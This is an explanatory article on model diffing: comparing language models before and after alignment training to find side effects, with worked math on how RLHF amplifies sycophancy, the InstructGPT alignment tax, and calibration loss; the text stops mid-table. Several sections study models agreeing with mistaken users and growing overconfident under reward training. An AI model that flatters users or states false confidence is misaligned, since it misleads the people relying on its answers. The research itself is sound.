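# Comparing Language Models Before and After Alignment Training to Find Unintended Side Effects

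## What alignment training does and what a before-and-after comparison measures

A large language model is first trained to predict text, and at this stage it is called a base model. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. If a user asks it a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because both patterns are common in its training text. Alignment training, which many papers call post-training, is the further training that developers use to turn a base model into a helpful, honest and safe assistant. It also has unintended side effects, which researchers look for by comparing the model before and after this training.

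What a comparison can show depends on what the training did and on which two models the researcher puts side by side.

### The stages and the signal in each

Few developers publish a full training recipe, but the research institute Ai2 has. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a model family with two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.

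Pretraining comes first and accounts for most of the training. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, and at each position training raised the probability of the token that came next. Midtraining continues this training on a smaller, higher-quality selection, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. A short stage on long documents then lets the model handle longer inputs. The result is the base model. Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining mix, so Olmo 3's base model had already trained on text in the style of an assistant. A comparison that starts from the base model misses whatever midtraining had changed.

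Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict text, but the text is now prompts paired with example responses. Each training step makes those responses more probable. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ai2 used about 2.3 million examples, with responses mostly from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Each example gives the model one response to imitate, but no information about which responses would have been worse.

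Preference training supplies that information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ai2 used DPO, and for the Think models it took the preferred responses from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model in the same family with 0.6 billion parameters. The contrast between the responses mattered more than the preferred responses themselves. Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning a 7B checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) directly on the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from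 70.3 to 64.5, while running DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes last. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training favors responses that pass. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, code runs against test cases, and other functions check whether a response obeyed constraints in the prompt. But about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the Think models are general chat, which no program can check, so another language model grades those responses between 0 and 1, and any bias in its grading also affects the training.

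### How a small bias in the reward becomes a large change in the model

RLHF and DPO aim at the same mathematical objective. Training should raise the expected reward, but it pays a penalty for moving away from the base model:

maximize: expected reward − (1/β) × KL(trained ‖ base)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β makes the penalty on this divergence weak, so training can move the model further from its starting point to increase reward. Many papers define β as the reciprocal of the quantity used here, so a large β in those papers means a strong penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLVR fits the same form, with a checker in place of the reward model.

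The objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r(x, y),

trained(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives in a few lines, treats the probability of each response as a free variable, requires that they sum to one, and sets the derivative of the objective to zero. That leaves the logarithm of the trained probability equal to the logarithm of the base probability, plus β times the reward, plus a constant. Exponentiating gives the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads it as an update of belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

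Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion, and the base model agrees 60% of the time and corrects the user 40% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction, and that β is 4. The formula multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, and leaves the weight of correction at 0.4. The weight of agreement rises from 0.6 to about 4.4. Dividing each weight by their total gives about 92% agreement and 8% correction. If β were 8, agreement would be about 99%.

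A small bias among raters is enough to produce a reward gap of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to fit a reward to pairwise choices, this gap corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing response in 62% of comparisons. So a mild majority among raters and a mild leaning in the base model together make the trained model almost certain to agree.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in general, any measurable behavior becomes more common under this objective exactly when it correlates positively, among the base model's own responses, with the exponential of β times the reward. The theorem applies to agreement, length or the use of bullet points, whether or not anyone meant to reward them. The shift is largest where the base model is undecided. If it had agreed with the mistaken user only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would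 have raised agreement to about 7%. The direction of the shift can also reverse as β grows, because a few rare responses with very high rewards come to dominate the average, so the effects of light training don't reliably predict those of heavier training.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training departs from it. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which they call common practice, to allow larger changes to the model. Without the penalty, training still tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which several correct solutions earn the same reward, and finds that the solution that is most likely at the start ends up with all the probability. Because the rewards are equal, this concentration comes from the training dynamics,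 which is one reason to expect less varied answers after alignment training even when the reward is unbiased.

### Four levels of comparison

Researchers can compare two models at four levels, and each asks for a different kind of access.

| Level | What the researcher compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Responses to the same prompts | Permission to send prompts to both models |
| Token probabilities | The probability each model gives to each possible next token in the same text | Logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), or at least the probabilities of the top few tokens |
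| Weights | The parameters, number by number | Both sets of weights, in the same architecture |
| Activations | The numbers each model computes internally while it processes the same text | Both sets of weights and the hardware to run them |

Users see a model's outputs, and outsiders can get nothing else from most commercial models. But sampling outputs is a poor way to detect changes in rare responses. If a response's probability rises a hundredfold, from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, it will still be missing from most sets of sixteen sampled responses. Token probabilities show the change without any sampling. Some closed models expose enough of these probabilities to be useful. For example, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini by the probability it gave to each answer label in a multiple-choice question.

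Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows how much each part of the network changed, but not what the changes mean. Activations are easier to interpret because researchers can break them into components that often stand for recognizable concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a concept that seems to exist only in the trained model may have been in the base model all along, in a slightly different internal direction. Finding a concept in the trained model also doesn't establish that the model uses it. The survey advises treating such findings as hypotheses, and testing one usually means checking whether the model's outputs change along with the concept.

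### Which model counts as "before"

Comparing an aligned model with its base model measures the total effect of alignment training, but requires the developer to have released the base model. Alibaba, for example, has not released one for Qwen 3 32B. Comparing a model with the version from the previous training stage measures a narrower effect and is more useful for finding causes. If a behavior is absent after SFT and present after DPO, the search for its cause can begin with the preference pairs.

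For a company about to replace a product, the relevant "before" is the previous release, because users will notice any difference between the two, whatever its cause. But the new release may also use different pretraining data or even a different architecture, so this comparison alone cannot show that alignment training caused a difference.

The phrase "model diffing" grew out of this last concern. Programmers review a new version of their software by reading the diff, a list of the lines that changed, rather than the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) wanted to review the safety of models in the same way. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, they trace the idea to 2018 and the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI that Chris Olah led. An early public description appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post by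 Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), written after long exchanges with Olah. There the aim is to find what differs between models in terms of high-level concepts, and one proposed use is to follow a single model through its training. Barez and colleagues define the term by internal differences, but they also discuss methods under that heading that need only the two models' responses. The broader sense, any study of what differs between two models, is more useful for work on side effects.

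### From a difference to a side effect

A claim that alignment training had a side effect has three parts: the models before and after training differ, the training caused the difference, and the designers did not intend it. Published comparisons often establish only that the models differ.

In a before-and-after comparison, a change in the prompt format or sampling settings can look like a change in the model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled from every model at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is), although the recommended value for the base model was higher.

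When two consecutive checkpoints of a model differ, the training stage between them is responsible, because nothing else changed the weights. But a stage combines a method, a dataset and dozens of settings, and finding out which of them mattered takes runs that vary one thing at a time. Dierking and colleagues did this with questions about everyday decisions, each with one answer for each pole of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each pole, twelve runs in all, and held everything else fixed. Under SFT, the models chose the favored side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also became steadily worse at taking the other side when prompted to. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker constraint to stay close to the base model made this loss worse at the same number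 of training steps, as one would expect if the training pressure itself were the cause.

Both effects spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. The formula for the ideal solution would not predict this spread because it treats each prompt separately. In a real network the same weights serve every prompt, so training on one topic can change the answers on another. Side effects can therefore arise from shared weights as well as from bias in the reward. The experiment used a deliberately one-sided signal, while commercial assistants train on many objectives at once, so the size of its effects is weak evidence about those assistants.

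The experiment separates intended from unintended effects unusually well. The trainers wanted the new default and got it, but they had not asked for a model that fails to take the other side on request. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default, which may be fine as long as it switches when the user turns out to be vegan. Outside such experiments, calling a change unintended requires some record of what the developers wanted. For example, Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without writing out its reasoning, gives short replies, and Ai2 reports adjusting the lengths of responses in the preference data to encourage concise answers. Without that report, a researcher might list brevity as a side effect of preference training.

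### Olmo 3 as a family for stage-by-stage comparison

Olmo 3 appears in so much of the recent work partly because Ai2 released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage of three training paths from the same base model. Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR, with different data. RL-Zero applies RLVR directly to the base model, so its changes cannot come from SFT or DPO. Ai2 also removed overlaps between the RL-Zero training questions and the base model's training text. Earlier studies of RLVR had mostly used models with undisclosed pretraining data, so an apparent gain from reinforcement learning might have come from test questions the model had already trained on.

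Testing intermediate checkpoints reveals changes that comparing only the first and last would miss. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 7B Think model scored 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after RLVR. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 45.8, 48.6 and 46.2 at the same stages. Comparing only the SFT and RLVR checkpoints would show a large gain on IFEval and almost no change on GPQA, but not the drop on IFEval or the temporary gain on GPQA after DPO. Each score is an average of three runs, though differences of two or three points may still be partly noise.

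A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if it uses the wrong starting checkpoint. Ai2 started the SFT stage of Instruct from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of the 7B checkpoints and found that, relative to the base model, answers were 62% less varied in meaning after Think SFT and 38% less varied after Instruct SFT. The Instruct stage therefore restored some variety, though comparing its checkpoint only with the base model would suggest that the Instruct data had reduced it.

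Olmo 3 is limited for studying side effects in particular because no human raters chose between the responses in its preference pairs. The pairs either match a strong model's response with a weak model's or, in part of the Instruct data, rely on a GPT model's judgments. Comparisons within the Olmo 3 family therefore cannot directly show how human raters' preferences affect a model.

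## 2021 to 2022: The first comparisons find lost benchmark scores and more sycophancy

Early comparisons of assistants before and after alignment training mostly looked for lost ability. Developers worried that training a model to be helpful and harmless would make it worse at ordinary tasks, and they called this loss the alignment tax. A high alignment tax would give companies a reason to keep using unaligned models.

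### The alignment tax

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic measured the alignment tax of a mild intervention without RLHF. They put a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, in front of each task. They also tried "context distillation", which trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it makes with it. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both methods lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing the formatting of the Lambada questions moved scores much more than the prompt did, so a researcher who didn't keep the formatting constant could have mistaken its effect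 for an alignment tax.

RLHF caused larger losses in benchmark scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from it. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for SFT and ranked model outputs to train the reward model. Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table gives results for the 175B models with a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot) and with none (zero-shot).

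| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
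| | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training on pretraining text during RLHF. The released InstructGPT used it. The full objective was

maximize: expected reward − k × KL(trained ‖ SFT) + γ × expected log-probability of pretraining text

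Here k sets the strength of the KL penalty, so it does the job of 1/β in the objective given earlier, and γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The remedy worked well on few-shot prompts and only partly on zero-shot ones. On zero-shot DROP it recovered about 2 of the 14 lost points. Most of that loss already appears in the SFT column, so RLHF was probably not its main source. (The SFT column is a guide rather than an exact midpoint, because OpenAI started RLHF from a separate SFT run.)

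Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix on their 1.3B model, a stronger KL penalty. They penalized divergence from GPT-3 itself and raised the penalty's coefficient to 100 times its default value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the prompts used in RLHF, which came from OpenAI's customers. It does little to prevent changes in the model's behavior on other kinds of text, although the same weights handle both.

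Some of the larger losses may reflect a new way of answering rather than lost ability. SQuADv2 and DROP are scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence loses points. On HellaSwag, where the model only chooses among given endings, RLHF lowered the score by 3 or 4 points. The benchmarks also covered a small part of what customers used the model for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

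Ouyang and colleagues found other changes by reading the outputs. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT listed the factors involved without predicting the outcome. The researchers suspected that the reward model may have learned to favor hedging because they had told raters to reward humility. InstructGPT also wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it, which is a predictable result of training a model to follow instructions.

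Later in 2022, the tax looked like a problem of small models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also from Anthropic, reports "severe" taxes after RLHF in small models, but the 13B and 52B models improved on zero-shot evaluations and performed about the same on few-shot ones. One possible explanation is that RLHF made these larger models better at working out what a task requires, which the examples in a few-shot prompt already show.

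But larger OpenAI models did not consistently lose less. In models trained without the pretraining text, few-shot SQuADv2 scores fell by 11 points at 1.3B, 10 at 6B and 18 at 175B. The two companies used different models, feedback and benchmarks, so the size of the loss must depend on some of these as well as on the number of parameters.

### Off-target effects in a 2026 model

Researchers now look for the alignment tax in untargeted behavior as well as in lost ability. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, which already answered like an assistant, on 519 short Korean replies in plain prose. The comparison therefore measures the effects of one late stage of training, not of all training since the base model. As intended, the share of responses with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length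 fell from nearly 1,500 characters to 152. Han then measured two behaviors that the training data had not targeted.

Han measured whether the model, when discussing securities, volunteered the warnings that Korean industry rules call for, such as the risk of losing the principal. A strict text detector found 27.6% of the required warnings before the style training and 6.1% after it. Han then told both models how long their answers should be. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percentage points at 400 characters or more, and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Shorter answers alone can therefore explain most of the loss, so the drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten the rules.

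These figures need some caution because which checkpoint produced which set of disclosure responses cannot be confirmed from Han's records. The detectors also behaved differently on the two models. The strict detector confirmed 68% of the warnings that the looser one found in the original model's text, but only 44% of those it found in the style-trained model's text.

The other behavior was declining to answer. KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias, includes questions that the given context cannot settle, so the correct answer is "unknown". Across three training runs, the style-trained models answered such questions 0.82 percentage points more often than the original model. This effect is small, and in two of the runs it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but control runs make it more convincing. Han trained three more copies on the same prompts with the long replies that had been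 rewritten to make the short ones, and these copies answered 1.53 points less often than the original model. The difference between the two groups was 2.34 points, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 3.60. The form of the target replies therefore mattered, though further controls did not establish whether the cause was length, missing hedges or something else.

When the style-trained model answered, it chose the stereotyped option about as often as before, in 86% of cases. Users would see more stereotyped answers mainly because the model declined to answer less often. Han does not conclude that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because the two models answered different sets of questions.

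Storing one checkpoint's weights in a compressed format raised its answer rate by 3.11 points, a larger change than the style training caused. Researchers who compare a compressed model with an uncompressed one could therefore easily mistake the effect of compression for a side effect of alignment training. In a later stage of the same project, the share of ordinary responses containing stray non-Korean text rose from 4.9% to 20.7% after preference training on safety examples. Fragments of simplified Chinese accounted for the increase.

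### Sycophancy in models with and without RLHF

Standard benchmarks only reveal changes in skills that someone has already written a test for. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) made new tests easier to produce by having language models write them. In the simplest version, researchers described a trait, one model wrote statements that a person with the trait would or would not endorse, and another model filtered out examples whose labels looked wrong. They produced 154 datasets this way, and human checkers agreed with most of the labels.

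To test for sycophancy, Perez and colleagues had a model write short first-person biographies of people with particular views, such as a political conservative or a liberal. Each biography came before a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. A sycophantic model picks the answer that the person described would favor, so its answer changes with the biography. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters at several points between zero and 1,000 steps of RLHF.

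Sycophancy rose with model size. On the philosophy and language-processing questions, the largest models matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and large models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as those trained with it.

RLHF therefore cannot be the only cause of sycophancy. People who talk to each other online often share opinions, so a model that predicts text well may predict a reply that agrees with the political views in a user's biography. In a base model, this test cannot distinguish flattery from an accurate prediction of how the conversation would continue.

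The flat result is weaker evidence that RLHF has no effect because the models already agree almost every time, which would make a biased reward hard to detect. The training that raised agreement from 60% to 92% in the earlier worked example would raise it only from 95% to about 99%.

Sycophancy can also grow without biased raters, in training that uses no human preferences. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Every example was accurate, yet the models they went on to study also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied seven forms of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers across repeated samples, rephrasings or answer formats. Sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and rose more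 often than it fell. They had made these models sycophantic on purpose, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial training.

But raters do seem to be biased. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that some forms of sycophancy increased during RLHF. In 2025, OpenAI attributed a sycophantic release of GPT-4o partly to giving short-term user feedback too much weight.

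Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a bias. Raters may favor responses that feel supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and reward responses that agree with it. They conjecture that if the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, but they do not test this.

### When a biased reward increases agreement

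Most of this evidence was observational, and it left open whether the reward or the training algorithm was at fault. The theorem from Shapira and colleagues that the previous section introduced separates the two by taking the reward as given. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with a mistaken user and 0 if it corrects them. Written out for agreement, the theorem is

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

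The covariance is taken over the base model's own responses, and Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the same responses. Because A has only two values, the formula can be written in terms of two groups:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among corrections. An undecided base model shifts most because of the factor p × (1 − p). The sign of the shift depends only on whether m₁ exceeds m₀.

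When training is light, β is small and exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so agreement rises if agreeing responses earn a higher *average* reward than corrections. This simpler condition, the mean-gap form, is easier to measure but can fail under heavier training.

Suppose the base model agrees half the time and every agreeing response earns a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 90% are dull and earn 0, and 10% are excellent and earn 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.3 for correction, so the mean gap predicts more sycophancy. With β at 0.5, m₁ is about 1.65 and m₀ about 1.35, and agreement rises to 55%. With β at 2, the excellent corrections raise m₀ to about 41, while m₁ is only about 7.4, and agreement falls to 15%.

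A similar effect occurs one step earlier, when the reward model learns from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether the learned reward favors agreement on average depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correction, which can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. For example, 90% of agreeing responses might win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the learned reward favors correction on average. How often raters choose the agreeing response is therefore an unreliable predictor of what training will do.

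Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreeing with the user over correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then generated several responses per prompt from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A checkpoint trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the SFT checkpoint it started from.

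The experiment is stronger evidence for the predicted direction than for the exact percentage, because different instructions produced the agreeing and the correcting responses, and an encouraging tone may have partly affected the reward models' scores. The experiment also suggests why studies of RLHF and sycophancy can disagree. If correction earns a higher reward on most prompts and agreement earns a higher reward on a large minority, the overall result depends on which prompts a study includes and how the model answered them before training.

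Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. During training, a penalty λ is subtracted whenever a response agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

In the example with β at 0.5, λ is about 0.40, and subtracting it returns agreement to exactly 50%. With β at 2, the penalty is zero because training already reduces agreement. The paper proves that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the base model, the one with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

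They have not tested the penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but they used the adjusted reward to choose among finished responses, not to train the model. Any version of the penalty needs a way to detect when a response endorses a false belief. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The correction also aims for the base model's level of sycophancy, so a model that agreed with 90% of mistaken users before RLHF could still agree with 90% afterward.

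## 2022 to 2023: Confidence stops matching accuracy

Alignment training can make a model's answers harder to rely on even if its accuracy doesn't change, because its confidence no longer indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to the token for each option, such as A or B.

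### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

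A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. If the same model gave every answer 62.5% confidence, matching its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer separate the stronger answers from the weaker ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and contrast ECE with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Confidence of 70% and 55% in the two groups would also give an ECE of zero, but a slightly better Brier score than a uniform 62.5% (0.229 against 0.234, where lower is better). ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins and whether they count every option or only the most likely one, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

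### Base models and the GPT-4 comparison

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, gave early evidence that large base models are well calibrated. The researchers tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Without the letters, a model might split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so neither probability would reflect its confidence in the answer. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52B model chose too rarely.

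Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test on a model trained with RLHF, and it looked badly miscalibrated. A well-known comparison appeared the next year in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It used a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and plotted the probability GPT-4 gave each option against how often that option was correct. The ECE was 0.007 before RLHF and 0.074 after it, about ten times as high. The base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tested, so the model had not become less knowledgeable overall.

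Developers did not routinely make this measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine reports on more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. One of the nine was the report on Olmo 3, even though that model's checkpoints would let researchers measure calibration after every training stage. Evidence on newer models therefore comes mostly from outside researchers working with open weights.

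### Why training on a reward reduces calibration

Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration because miscalibration raises its training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Suppose a model puts 70% on its preferred answer to each of a group of two-option questions and is right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, the minimum for any single value. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. The paper assumes, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. SFT minimizes the same loss, but RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not, so the theory gives no reason to expect models to stay calibrated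 after them.

Training on a reward favors the most likely answer, even when the reward is for correctness alone. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 3 in the formula for the ideal trained model. On some questions, the base model gives its preferred option a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If the model cannot tell which of these questions it will get wrong, its preferred option earns 0.6 on average and the other option earns 0.4. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred option by exp(3 × 0.2), or about 1.8, which raises its probability from 60% to 73%, although it is still correct only 60% of the time. On questions where the base model gives 90% and is right 90% of the time, the same training raises its confidence to 99%.

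Graders who prefer confident answers can add to the problem, particularly in how a model words its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, statements expressing certainty 0.8, and statements expressing doubt −1.9. These gaps are much larger than the 0.5 that was enough to make a model agree with nearly every mistaken user in the earlier example. Graders can also prefer hedged answers, which may be why InstructGPT hedged too much.

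Benchmarks give developers a further reason to train models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1).

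Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from benchmark scoring. The incentive also exists in training, since Olmo 3's mathematics reward would give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. But sharpening explains the GPT-4 plot better than the scoring of abstentions or a preference for confident wording. Neither of those explains it very well, because that test offered only four options and measured the probabilities directly.

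Some loss of calibration may be desirable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model must get some arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that responded "I don't know" instead would be more useful, even though it would be less well calibrated by their measure, which compares the probabilities of whole responses with the training text.

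### What temperature and stated confidence repair

If alignment training mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, flattening them should undo much of the damage. Temperature rescaling does this by dividing every logit by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three evaluations. In the worked example above, T = 2.5 would bring 73% back to 60%, but 99% down to 86%, a little below the original 90%, so a single temperature is only an approximate fix. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because the shift after RLHF varies, and reports improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

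Temperature rescaling doesn't change which option is most likely, so it doesn't reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But it does little for people who only read the model's text. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that even at the maximum temperature, models still produced expressions of certainty more readily than expressions of doubt. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature could correct. Another option is further training with a calibration term added to the fine-tuning loss, as Xiao, Hou and colleagues do in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They distinguish a regime where this can restore calibration from one where it cannot.

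Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) write that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that these statements were better calibrated than the token probabilities of models trained with RLHF. But they got worse results from stated confidence when they tested six open models, asking for a percentage for each of the four options in MMLU questions. In chat format, the aligned models had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.22 when the researchers used the option probabilities. The base models also did poorly when asked for percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39.

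Rating all four options is harder than rating only the chosen answer, because three are wrong and a model that rates them all highly builds up a large error. Still, the ratings were inconsistent, since confidence across the options should add up to 100% but averaged between about 200% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

### How much of the loss is in the weights

Most comparisons change both the model and the prompt format. The base model completes plain text, while the aligned model replies in a chat template, formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two changes by also running each aligned model on the base model's plain prompt. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, computed from the option probabilities.

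| Model | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
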